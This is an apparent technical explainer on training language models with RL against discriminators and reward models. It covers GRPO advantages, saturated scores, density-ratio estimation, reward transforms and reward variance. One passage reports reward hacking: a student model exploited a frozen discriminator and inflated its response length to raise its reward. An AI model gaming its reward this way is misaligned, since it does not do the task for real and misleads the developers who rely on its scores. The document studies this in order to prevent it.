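# When a detector, critic or judge becomes too strong to train a model against

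## How a model is trained against a detector

Developers can train a language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and an algorithm changes its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A simple program can check an arithmetic answer but can't judge a story or an argument, so developers often take the score from a second model. That model may estimate the probability that a human wrote the text, predict which of two answers a user would prefer, or decide whether an answer survives an opponent's criticism. The model being trained is the *policy*, which defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. Any model whose score serves as the reward is a *detector*. A detector that learns to tell two sources of text apart, such as human authors and the policy, is a *discriminator*.

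A more accurate detector often makes for better training, but not always. For example, a policy might write eight drafts of a story for one prompt, and a discriminator might give every draft a 2% probability of human authorship. The discriminator is right about all eight, since a model wrote them. One draft may still be much better than the rest, but the identical scores don't show which, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

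### The training loop

Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Right in the Right Way*, 2026) trained a model to write stories using a discriminator of this kind. One round of their training loop works as follows.

1. The training program draws a prompt. Theirs came from a set of 25,000 Reddit writing prompts, each with a highly rated human story attached.
2. The policy samples eight stories for the prompt. It was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had already had a round of ordinary training on the human stories. With 128 prompts per step, each step produces 1,024 stories.
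3. The discriminator scores each story. It is a copy of the same language model with a classification layer on top, and its output D is the estimated probability that a human wrote the story. Its input is a short description of the story's plot, style and tone, which another model writes. When the discriminator received the raw stories, it relied heavily on their length.
4. A rule turns the score into a reward. The simplest rule uses D itself. Damani and colleagues multiply D by 1 if a separate judge model prefers the story to the human one, and by 0 if it does not.
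5. The learning algorithm updates the policy, so that the stories with above-average rewards become likelier.
6. The discriminator gets its own update, on human stories with the label 1 and recent policy outputs with the label 0. Then the next prompts come in.

Many systems don't update the detector while training a model against it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat assistants, the detector is a *reward model*, which learns from comparisons between outputs to score how good an output is. Developers typically train it once on a fixed set of comparisons and then freeze it. The alternative is to co-train the detector, which means repeatedly refitting it on the model's current outputs.

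Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared a frozen discriminator with a co-trained one in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained a small "student" model to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat from its text alone, and rewarded it using a discriminator that had learned to score GPT-5-Chat's responses above the student's. They trained the frozen discriminator on an early student's outputs for two passes over the data, then left it fixed. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting a weakness in this discriminator and producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's own responses averaged about 330 tokens on the main test set. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward by exploiting the detector's errors instead of doing the task better. When the discriminator was co-trained with the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

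A middle option is to retrain the reward model between rounds. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a variant that does this, using new outputs from the policy mixed with 10% of older data. Its reason is that an old reward model may no longer be able to supervise the current policy.

So refitting has a clear benefit, but it can also lead to the eight identical scores. A frozen detector can be too confident at the start, but the policy may then move to outputs on which the detector is less confident. A co-trained detector can become too confident again each time the policy improves, because it is refitted to the new outputs.

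### From a score to an update

The policy update in step 5 uses a *policy gradient*. For each sampled output, the algorithm works out which change in the weights would make that output more likely. It then multiplies the change by a number that expresses how good the output was. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, gives the general shape, which for a whole output comes to:

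change in weights ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(output | prompt)

Here π is the policy's probability for the output, the gradient ∇ log π is the direction that raises that probability, and Ψ is the score for how good the output was. Training makes the output more likely when Ψ is positive and less likely when Ψ is negative.

Using the raw reward as Ψ works poorly because it makes the gradient noisy. If every reward is positive, the algorithm raises the probability of every draft it samples, good or bad. The probabilities of all possible outputs must sum to one, so these increases compete, and any amount of reward that all outputs share has no effect on average. In a single batch, though, its effect does not fully cancel, and the remainder is noise. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline, which is any number that depends on the prompt but not on the output, does not change the expected gradient. A good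 baseline removes much of the noise.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, gets its baseline from an extra network that predicts the expected reward and is typically about as large as the policy. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without that network. It samples a group of outputs to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The *advantage* of output i, which takes the place of Ψ, is

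A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token in the output receives the same advantage. (The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy, and it can penalize drift away from a reference model.)

Adding a constant c to every reward also raises the mean by c, so each difference R_i − mean stays the same, as does the standard deviation. A discriminator that scores the eight drafts around 0.52 therefore gives the same training signal as one that scores them around 0.02 with the same gaps. The table shows examples for groups of eight in which at most one draft stands out.

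| Rewards in the group | GRPO advantage: best draft / each other draft | Reward minus mean only: best draft / each other draft |
|---|---|---|
| all eight 0.02 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| one 0.03, seven 0.02 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 0.00875 / −0.00125 |
| one 0.53, seven 0.52 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 0.00875 / −0.00125 |
| one 1, seven 0 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 0.875 / −0.125 |

The first row shows the case of the eight drafts. Every advantage is zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update, though other prompts in the batch may still change the policy. This happens regularly, especially when the reward is pass or fail. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of training on mathematics with groups of eight, notes that a prompt drops out of the update whenever all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed. In a run that trained a model to assess image quality, *MR-IQA-2* (2026) counted 3,282 such groups out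 of 20,832, or 15.75%.

A common response is to discard these groups and sample more. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with some successes and some failures. In the image-quality work, this cut the share of empty groups to zero but needed 1.87 times as many samples and about 40% more training time, and the final system went back to plain GRPO. Resampling also seems a poor fit for a confident discriminator, because its probabilities will rarely be identical. A group with scores of 0.0201 and 0.0202 would pass a filter that removes only exact ties.

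Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences in such a nearly flat group. As the second and fourth rows of the table show, GRPO turns a gap of 0.01 into the same advantages as a gap of 1. This is useful if the small gap reflects a real difference between the drafts, but if it is an accident of the discriminator's training, the policy is trained on that accident as strongly as it would be on a real difference. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all attempts get the same reward. The paper proposes a version called Dr. GRPO that keeps only the reward minus the group mean. For pass-or-fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that GRPO weights a small improvement by 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the success rate. This weight is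 2 at a success rate of one half and about 10 at a success rate of 1%.

Damani and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation of the scores. When scores cluster near 0.02, their system makes almost no update, whereas standard GRPO would make a large and possibly arbitrary one. A flat reward can therefore cause a policy to stop learning or to learn noise, depending partly on whether the algorithm includes this division.

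### What accuracy and AUC measure

Developers usually report a detector's strength as accuracy or AUC. *Accuracy* is the share of texts that the detector assigns to the right source, given some cut-off, such as calling every text with D above 0.5 human. *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen human text scores higher than a randomly chosen model text, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that scores every human text above every model text has an AUC of 1.

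Accuracy and AUC measure how well the detector separates two sources, and neither depends on how it orders the outputs of one source. Suppose the human stories all score above 0.9 and the eight drafts score between 0.01 and 0.08. Accuracy and AUC are both perfect, and they stay perfect however the eight scores are shuffled among the drafts, because every human story still scores higher than every draft. But if the shuffle gives the worst draft 0.08 and the best 0.01, the worst draft gets the highest advantage in GRPO, and the policy learns to write drafts like it.

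A detector with a mediocre AUC, which often misclassifies the policy's better drafts as human, may still rank those drafts sensibly. In theory, a perfectly fitted discriminator also ranks them by how much more likely each is to have come from a human than from the policy. But a high AUC on a test set is weak evidence that a real discriminator comes close to that ideal among the texts it rejects. Testing this would require comparing its ranking of several outputs to the same prompt with an independent ranking, such as one by human readers.

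Accuracy is still useful for telling when a discriminator is getting too far ahead of the policy. To prevent this, Damani and colleagues update their discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch falls below 80%.

### Where the method comes from

The idea of training one network against another that tries to detect its output comes from image generation. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) paired a generator, which turns random noise into an image, with a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. The paper compares the pair to counterfeiters and police. In its experiments, the two networks took turns, with one discriminator update for each generator update, because training the discriminator to completion every time would have taken too much computation and led it to overfit.

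Two years later, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the idea to behaviour. Its policies learned nine simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, from an expert's recorded movements. The discriminator was trained to distinguish the policy's actions from the expert's, and a policy-gradient method used its output as the training signal. (The labels are the reverse of Goodfellow's, so a D near 1 marks the policy's own behaviour.) On the humanoid task, the policy matched the expert with every amount of expert data tested, though it needed a lot of practice in the simulator.

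Text posed a separate difficulty. With images, both networks are differentiable, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on these methods explains, so the generator can learn from the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to the image, which indicates how to adjust each pixel. A language model, however, picks tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and this sampling step blocks the gradient. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that a "slight change" to a word makes little sense, because probably no token corresponds to it.

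They solved this by treating the generator as a policy and the discriminator's probability as its reward, and they periodically retrained the discriminator on equal numbers of real and generated sequences. The discriminator could score only finished sequences, so they estimated each token's value by completing the text several times from that point and averaging the scores. Current systems mostly skip that estimate and give every token in an output the same advantage, but they still use the score as a reward.

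A gradient through the discriminator gives a direction for improvement even from a single image. A reward is only one number per output, so the policy has to find that direction by comparing outputs. This makes text training especially dependent on differences between scores. Even with the gradient available, Goodfellow and colleagues ran into an early form of the same problem. At the start of training, the generator's images were so poor that the discriminator could reject them with high confidence, and the generator's loss went flat. They left the discriminator as it was and changed the formula that turned its score into a loss.

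## How a confident detector produces a flat reward

Goodfellow and colleagues fixed their flat loss without changing the discriminator, so its scores must still have contained useful information. A confident detector's scores sometimes contain a good ranking that the reward formula hides, or sometimes no ranking worth recovering. Knowing what score a perfectly trained discriminator would give helps tell these cases apart.

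### The score of an ideal discriminator

For a given prompt, let ρ(y) be the probability that the wanted source, such as human authors, produces the output y, and let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces it. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of texts from each. Its training objective adds log D(y) for a text from the wanted source and log(1 − D(y)) for a text from the policy. On average, the contribution of each possible output y is

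ρ(y) log D(y) + π(y) log(1 − D(y))

Weng (2019), in *From GAN to WGAN*, works through the next step. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to D(y) is zero, which means ρ/D = π/(1 − D), and therefore

D*(y) = ρ(y) / (ρ(y) + π(y))

The ideal score depends only on the *density ratio* ρ/π, which is how much likelier the output is under the wanted source than under the policy. If human authors are one forty-ninth as likely as the policy to write a particular story, its D* is 0.02. The *logit* is the raw number that the network computes before a sigmoid function squeezes it into a probability. For the ideal discriminator it is

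log(D* / (1 − D*)) = log(ρ / π)

or about −3.9 for that story. (With eight policy outputs for every human text in the training data, all logits would drop by log 8, or about 2.1. The gaps between them would stay the same.)

Long texts push the ideal logit far from zero, because the log ratio of a whole text is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Suppose the policy's next-token probabilities are very close to the human ones, with an average log ratio of only −0.01 per token on the policy's own text. Over a 1,000-token story this adds up to a logit of −10, or a probability of about 0.00005. If the token-level differences are small and roughly independent, the logits of individual drafts have a standard deviation of about 4.5. An ideal discriminator would then reject nearly every draft, even though their logits differ a great deal. Probabilities this close to 0 or 1 barely differ between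 outputs, which is called *saturation*.

### The perfect-discrimination result

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) examines why the updates to an image generator get worse as its discriminator gets better. The explanation depends on the *support* of each source, roughly the set of images it can produce. If the supports of the real and generated images are closed and bounded and have no image in common, there is a smooth discriminator that scores exactly 1 on every real image and exactly 0 on every generated one, and its slope is zero at all of them.

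The proof uses two such sets, one of real images and one of generated images, separated by some distance δ. D can equal 1 within δ/3 of the real set, equal 0 within δ/3 of the generated set, and change smoothly in between. Every image in either set then lies in a region where D is constant, so a small change to its pixels doesn't change its score, and the generator has no signal to learn from.

For images, separate supports are close to the normal case. In Weng's example, a generator turns 100 random numbers into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Its pictures can fill only a thin sheet in the 4,096-dimensional space of all such pictures, and real photographs seem to lie on a thin sheet too. Two such sheets may cross, but their overlap is almost always negligible, and Arjovsky and Bottou prove that the result then holds for almost every image.

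The usual measure of mismatch between the two sources also fails. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* KL(π‖ρ) is the average of log(π/ρ) over the policy's outputs, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) is the average of KL(ρ‖m) and KL(π‖m), where m is the halfway distribution (ρ + π)/2. Against an ideal discriminator, the objective in Goodfellow and colleagues' original method equals 2 JSD − 2 log 2, so a generator that lowers the objective lowers the JSD. But when the supports do not overlap, the JSD stays at its maximum of log 2 whether the generated images are nearly right or far off, so the generator's reward does not improve as the supports move closer together.

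A real discriminator only approximates the perfect one. Arjovsky and Bottou show that if its values and slopes are within ε of the perfect discriminator's, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than M × ε/(1 − ε), where M bounds how much the generated images change with the generator's weights. As the discriminator approaches perfection, ε and the gradient both go to zero.

They checked this by training a standard image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, freezing it, and then training a new discriminator against each frozen version from scratch. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images were already very good. As the discriminator trained, they measured the gradient that the frozen generator would have received. The size of this gradient fell by up to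 five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator iterations. Since the generator never changed, only the discriminator's improvement can explain the drop.

Arjovsky and Bottou then repeated the measurement with the replacement loss, −log D. This time the gradient grew as the discriminator improved, but its direction was unreliable. Its variance also grew, and applying these updates made the images noticeably worse. The gradient of −log D is the slope of D divided by D. Close to a perfect discriminator, both are nearly zero, so small errors in either one dominate the result. If the errors are independent random noise, each coordinate of the update follows a distribution centred on zero with infinite variance, though they concede that full independence is too strong an assumption.

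### What carries over to text

A policy-gradient update uses only the scores of finished outputs, so zero slope does no harm as long as different drafts get different scores. This also removes the original reason for preferring log D. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) reward a chat model with log D in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, but they point out that the original argument concerned gradients passing through a differentiable generator. That argument doesn't establish stronger gradients or better stability when the reward is a sampled number.

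The assumption of separate supports fails too. A language model computes its next-token probabilities with a softmax function, which never returns exactly zero, so the policy gives every string some probability. Provided that a human has some chance of writing the string as well, however small, the ideal logit is finite. An ideal discriminator therefore still ranks every draft, even if it gives all of them a probability below 0.001. (The ranking is by density ratio, which isn't the same as quality. A competent story of a type that the policy writes far too often gets a low score.)

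Real discriminators learn from a finite sample, which brings back much of the problem. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (Sinn and Rawat, 2017) derives the best possible discriminator when the objective covers only the sampled examples and nothing limits the discriminator's shape. To score a text, this discriminator divides the number of times it occurs among the human examples by the number of times it occurs among the human examples and policy outputs combined. Long texts almost never repeat, so every human example gets 1 and every policy output gets 0. The objective does not constrain the score of any text outside the sample. The analysis covers discrete outputs as well as images, and Sinn and Rawat regard the finite sample as the main reason for vanishing gradients, which is a simpler explanation than thin sheets.

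No real network behaves quite like this, because its limited capacity forces it to generalize. But its score for a new draft then depends on the examples it happened to generalize from. A weak policy produces kinds of text that humans rarely write. The human sample contains few examples of them, so the discriminator has to extrapolate when it ranks these drafts.

When two sources differ greatly, a classifier can tell them apart almost perfectly even with a poor estimate of the density ratio. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the *density-chasm problem* in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, and they found it whenever the KL divergence between the sources exceeded about 20 nats. (A log ratio of one nat is a factor of about 2.7.) One of their tests used a very narrow and a very broad bell curve, and a classifier with the correct mathematical form and a single unknown parameter. They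 found the parameter by trying a grid of values, so the finite sample was the only remaining source of error. With 10,000 examples the estimate was still far off, and an exponential increase in the sample reduced the error only linearly. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) shows that this happens because the classifier's loss gets flatter around its optimum as the two distributions move apart, so many wrong ratios fit the data almost as well as the right one.

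*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates the problem with two bell curves of variance 1, centred on m and −m. The true logit at a point x is 2mx. If m is large, samples from the two curves will probably not overlap. The classifier can then always lower its loss by making the slope steeper, so the fitted slope grows without limit even though the true slope is 2m. In this one-dimensional case the classifier is overconfident but still ranks all points correctly, because any positive slope gives the same order. Text offers many more ways to separate two samples, and the classifier may learn one, such as length or a formatting habit, that is a poor guide to which of the policy's drafts is most like human writing.

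An average difference of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, so a discriminator that reads full stories probably estimates the density ratio poorly most of the time. Rhodes and colleagues proposed estimating the ratio in several small steps, and later methods have improved on this, but widely separated sources remain a standard hard test. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) uses two bell curves whose centres are 4 standard deviations apart in every dimension, which gives 8 nats per dimension and more than 20 nats in three dimensions. A cruder but more practical response is to show the discriminator less, such as a short description of each story. The description contains fewer differences between human and model than the story does, which lowers the KL divergence and makes the ratio easier to estimate.

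### Three causes of a flat reward

The drafts may not differ in anything the detector measures. The discriminator of Wiliński and colleagues receives only eight numbers per response: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the shares of five topics, and the length. Two responses with the same eight numbers get the same score. In one test, they trained one discriminator for adult users and one for children to separate demonstrations by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from responses by a smaller model. The AUC was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. Each discriminator then picked the best of 16 responses by the smaller model to the same prompt, and a separate judge model compared that pick with a random one from the other 15. Leaving out ties, the pick won 54.1% of the comparisons for adults, hardly distinguishable from chance, and 62.7% for children. The 16 responses were rather alike, which Wiliński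 and colleagues think is a plausible reason why such a high AUC brought only a modest gain. When drafts are alike in the measured respects, their logits are nearly equal, and changing the reward formula won't help unless the policy also produces more varied drafts or the detector gets a richer input.

Overfitting is another cause. The discriminator fits its training examples so closely that it gives every draft from the policy an extreme logit. These logits may well differ between drafts, but the differences reflect chance features of the training sample. Two signs of overfitting are that the discriminator is much more accurate on its training texts than on fresh ones, and that two discriminators trained on different samples rank the same drafts differently.

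Converting logits to rewards can also nearly erase meaningful differences between them. *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in training video models with discriminators that judge whether the motion in a clip looks real. Each clip's advantage was its reward minus the batch average. When the reward was the probability D, the sigmoid compressed the advantages until they had almost no variance, and training effectively stalled. With the raw logit as the reward, the advantages were well separated and the model learned. The method does not divide by the standard deviation, so nothing later in the calculation offset the sigmoid's compression.

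If the logits within a group are nearly equal, the detector barely distinguishes between the drafts. If the logits are spread out but the probabilities are not, the conversion to probabilities is compressing the differences, though the spread might still come from overfitting. Only an independent ranking of the same drafts can show whether the differences are worth learning from.

### Choosing a conversion

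A developer can transform a discriminator's score, D, before training on it. *Improved generator objectives for GANs* (2016) observes that when a discriminator recovers the density ratio, the developer can choose the generator's objective separately from the discriminator's. In reinforcement learning, the developer chooses a function g and uses g(D) as the reward. Damani and colleagues analyse four such functions. They show that with an ideal discriminator, the average reward measures an *f-divergence* between the policy and the human source, which is a mismatch computed by averaging some function of the density ratio. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) describes the same link for imitation learning in general.

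The table adds log D to their four. The last column shows the difference in reward between a draft with a logit of −6 and one with a logit of −9.

| Reward g(D) | Range | Divergence in the average reward | Divergence that one policy step lowers | Gap between logits −9 and −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 to 1 | Vincze–Le Cam | KL(ρ‖m) | 0.0023 |
| log D | −∞ to 0 | KL(π‖ρ) − KL(π‖m) | KL(π‖ρ) − 2 JSD | 3.00 |
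| Logit, log(D/(1−D)) | −∞ to ∞ | KL(π‖ρ) | KL(π‖ρ) | 3.00 |
| Softplus of the logit, −log(1−D) | 0 to ∞ | KL(π‖m) | 2 JSD | 0.0024 |
| Square root of the odds, √(D/(1−D)) | 0 to ∞ | Squared Hellinger | Squared Hellinger | 0.039 |

(The Vincze–Le Cam divergence is the sum of (ρ − π)²/(ρ + π) over all outputs. The squared Hellinger distance is 1 minus the sum of √(ρπ).)

The two divergence columns differ because the average reward depends on the policy both through the outputs it samples and through the discriminator, which adapts to it. Damani and colleagues' result assumes a discriminator that is ideal for whatever the policy currently is, but a single policy update treats the discriminator as fixed. With the reward D, for instance, the update points in the direction that lowers KL(ρ‖m), not the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. Arjovsky and Bottou derived the entry for log D and found it odd, because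 the JSD has a minus sign and so pushes the two distributions apart. In theory, an unrestricted policy with an ideal discriminator does best when π equals ρ under all five rewards. The choice of reward still affects how the policy gets there and how well training works when the discriminator is not ideal.

When the discriminator firmly rejects a draft, the odds D/(1−D) and the softplus are both almost equal to D, and just as flat. The softplus grows without limit only for drafts that the discriminator accepts. The square root of the odds shrinks half as fast on the logarithmic scale, which helps somewhat, but it reaches 90 at a logit of +9, so a single draft that fools the discriminator could dominate a batch. Only log D and the logit keep the full gap between rejected drafts. For accepted drafts, log D flattens out while the logit keeps growing.

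Damani and colleagues nevertheless chose plain D, for two reasons. Their reward is zero for a story that fails the separate judge model, so the discriminator's part has to be positive. With the logit, a story that passed the judge with a D of 0.02 would get −3.9, less than a story that failed. They also wanted bounded rewards, since one extreme value can dominate an update. Both reasons make sense for their system, which also limits how accurate the discriminator can get. The first doesn't apply to a system without such a gate, where only the differences within a group matter. Even with a gate, clipping the logit to the range from −10 to 10 and adding 10 gives a bounded reward that is never negative.

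Several recent systems use the logit. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies to imitate a teacher, uses it directly as the reward. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) has a stronger reason to use it, because its language model has continuous intermediate states and the gradient can therefore pass through the detector. That detector estimates the probability V that an unfinished output will turn out correct. The gradient of V is the gradient of the logit times V(1−V), which is about 0.001 when V is 0.001. Using the logit removes this factor without changing the direction of each sample's gradient. Accuracy fell when the researchers used V itself.

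### Four drafts, two rewards

Suppose a policy writes four drafts for one prompt, and the discriminator's logits are −9, −8, −7 and −6. The table compares D and the logit as rewards. For each reward, it shows the advantages after subtracting the group's mean, and then after also dividing by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does.

| Logit | D | D: minus mean | D: divided as well | Logit: minus mean | Logit: divided as well |
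|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 0.00012 | −0.00084 | −0.91 | −1.5 | −1.34 |
| −8 | 0.00034 | −0.00063 | −0.68 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| −7 | 0.00091 | −0.00005 | −0.05 | +0.5 | +0.45 |
| −6 | 0.00247 | +0.00151 | +1.64 | +1.5 | +1.34 |

Without the division, the advantages from D are about a thousand times smaller than those from the logit. How much this slows training depends on the rest of the system. Adam, the most common optimizer, divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so it can largely compensate if all prompts have equally tiny rewards. It can't compensate if one prompt has tiny rewards and the others have rewards a thousand times larger. A penalty for drifting from the reference model doesn't shrink with the reward, so the penalty may outweigh the reward.

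Dividing by the standard deviation brings the advantages from D back to an ordinary size but leaves their proportions unchanged, because it multiplies every difference in the group by the same number. The logits are evenly spaced, but in terms of D the step from −7 to −6 is more than seven times as large as the step from −9 to −8. As a result, only the best draft gets a positive advantage. The second-best draft gets −0.05, so the policy learns next to nothing from it, whereas the logit reward gives it +0.45. Rounding can remove the differences entirely. If the detector reports its probabilities to two decimal places, all four drafts score 0.00, and no later step can separate them.

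Dividing by the standard deviation still magnifies noise when the reward is the logit. Suppose the four drafts are equally good, with a true logit of −7.5, but small errors in the discriminator produce −7.55, −7.52, −7.48 and −7.45. With division, the advantages are −1.31, −0.53, +0.53 and +1.31, almost the same as for drafts that really differ by three nats. If the system only subtracts the mean, the largest advantage is 0.05, which is about right for drafts that hardly differ. So the logit works better without the division, as in the system of Ye and colleagues.

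Larger errors can reverse the sign of an advantage, and a discriminator that is extrapolating will make them. If it gives the worst draft a logit of −6.5 instead of −9, that draft's mean-only advantage under the logit reward goes from −1.5 to about +0.4, and the policy learns to write more like it. With D as the reward and no division, the same error moves the advantage by only 0.001, because the policy learns almost nothing about rejected drafts from that reward. Adding the division removes this protection, and the worst draft gets an advantage of +0.25.

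Ye and colleagues use clipping to keep the unbounded logit stable. Clipping limits the damage from extreme errors, but applying it to the logits can make the group flat again. A floor of −5, for example, would give all four drafts the same reward. Clipping the advantages after subtracting the mean avoids this, because the subtraction has already removed the drafts' shared distance from zero.

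## Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A discriminator only has to separate the policy's drafts from human ones, but a reward model learns directly to rank outputs for the same prompt. In the standard Bradley–Terry method, the model gives each output a score r and predicts that y is better than y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the sigmoid function. Training raises this probability for pairs in which y is the preferred output.

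A reward model can rank every output correctly and still give them almost equal scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, and their experiments show a milder slowdown.

### Order and distance

For a reward model, *accuracy* means the share of output pairs that it puts in the right order. The right order comes from a *ground-truth reward* r_G, an idealized function that expresses what people actually want:

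accuracy = P[sign(r(y) − r(y′)) = sign(r_G(y) − r_G(y′))]

Accuracy is *on-policy* if the pairs come from the policy being trained and *off-policy* if they come from elsewhere, as in most benchmarks.

*Reward variance* is the variance of the reward over the policy's own outputs to one prompt:

Var(r) = E[(r(y) − r̄)²] = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

Here r̄ is the policy's average reward on the prompt, and y and y′ are two independent samples from the policy. The second form shows that reward variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two samples. An output that the policy almost never produces adds very little to the variance.

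Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while variance depends on the distances between them. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write each of four answers, ordered from worst (A) to best (D). The table compares two reward models.

| Reward model | A | B | C | D | Accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order, small gaps | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 100% | 0.000125 |
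| Wrong order except for D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.157 |

The second model correctly ranks only the three pairs that include D. But its rewards have more than a thousand times the variance, and a policy trained on it will learn to write D much sooner.

### The three theorems

Razin and colleagues analyse an idealized version of policy-gradient training, with exact gradients and very small steps. Let t_γ be the time until the policy's expected reward on a prompt has risen by γ. Their first theorem gives a minimum for this time:

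t_γ ≥ C × V^(−1/3)

V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The theorem holds whether t_γ refers to the reward model's own score or to the ground-truth reward. If the variance is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer.

The reason is easiest to see for a *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable logit for every possible output. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the logit of y is π(y)(r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the expected reward. Since π(y)² is never larger than π(y), the squares of these derivatives add up to at most the reward variance. The gradient's norm is therefore at most the standard deviation of the reward. A language model shares its weights across outputs, but its gradient also shrinks with the variance. The proof shows that the higher derivatives shrink too, so a small gradient can't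 grow quickly once training starts.

The theorem gives only a minimum training time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning. The constant C falls with the square of the maximum output length, which makes the minimum very loose for a real language model. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The second theorem concerns tabular policies and uses the same construction as the table above. Choose any large number T, and give every possible output a reward between 0 and 1/T, in the correct order. This reward model is perfectly accurate, but its variance is at most 1/T², and t_γ grows at least in proportion to T. Now choose one output y* whose true reward is more than γ above the policy's initial average. Give it a reward of 1, and give all the others small rewards in reverse order. If there are n possible outputs, this model gets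 at most a fraction 2/n of all pairs right. Yet t_γ is at most of the order of 1/π₀(y*), where π₀(y*) is the initial policy's probability of writing y*. (If that probability is one in a billion, even this "fast" model could be very slow.)

The full theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy. At nearly every level, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so low accuracy is not an advantage in itself.

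According to the third theorem, the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose a prompt has two good answers. One reward model gives 1 to the first answer and −1 to everything else, and another does the same for the second answer. A policy that often writes the first answer and almost never the second learns quickly from the first reward model. The second gives −1 to nearly everything this policy writes, so training with it can take arbitrarily long. The result reverses for a policy with the opposite probabilities, even if both policies start with the same expected true reward. A leaderboard that scores reward models without reference to a policy can't account for this dependence.

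### The main experiment

To test this, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the ground-truth reward because it was easier to query than human judges. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model that they had first trained on example responses. They then trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The reward models differed in the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy itself, with the other pairs taken from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The researchers also trained policies directly on ArmoRM's reward and on a low-variance version of it, made by multiplying the rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts.

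| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM, low-variance version | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These variances are on a common scale because Razin and colleagues divided each reward model's rewards by their standard deviation across 5,000 sampled outputs, 10 for each of 500 prompts. Each model's total variance is then 1, part of it between prompts and part between outputs to the same prompt. The part between outputs to the same prompt, which is what a policy can learn from, is about 63% of the first model's variance but only about 26% of ArmoRM's. Much of ArmoRM's variance comes from some prompts getting higher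 scores than others, whatever the policy writes.

The training algorithm was RLOO, which computes each output's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other outputs to the same prompt, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. With two outputs per prompt, as here, the advantage is the difference between their rewards, so its average square is twice the reward variance.

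Over the six epochs of training, the low-variance version of ArmoRM raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. After one epoch, the gain in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance, −0.283 with on-policy accuracy and −0.507 with off-policy accuracy.

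These correlations cover only six reward models: the five trained ones and the low-variance version of ArmoRM. On-policy accuracy and variance rank the five trained models in the same order, so we can't tell from them which of the two matters. The contrast between accuracy and variance comes from the sixth model, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow.

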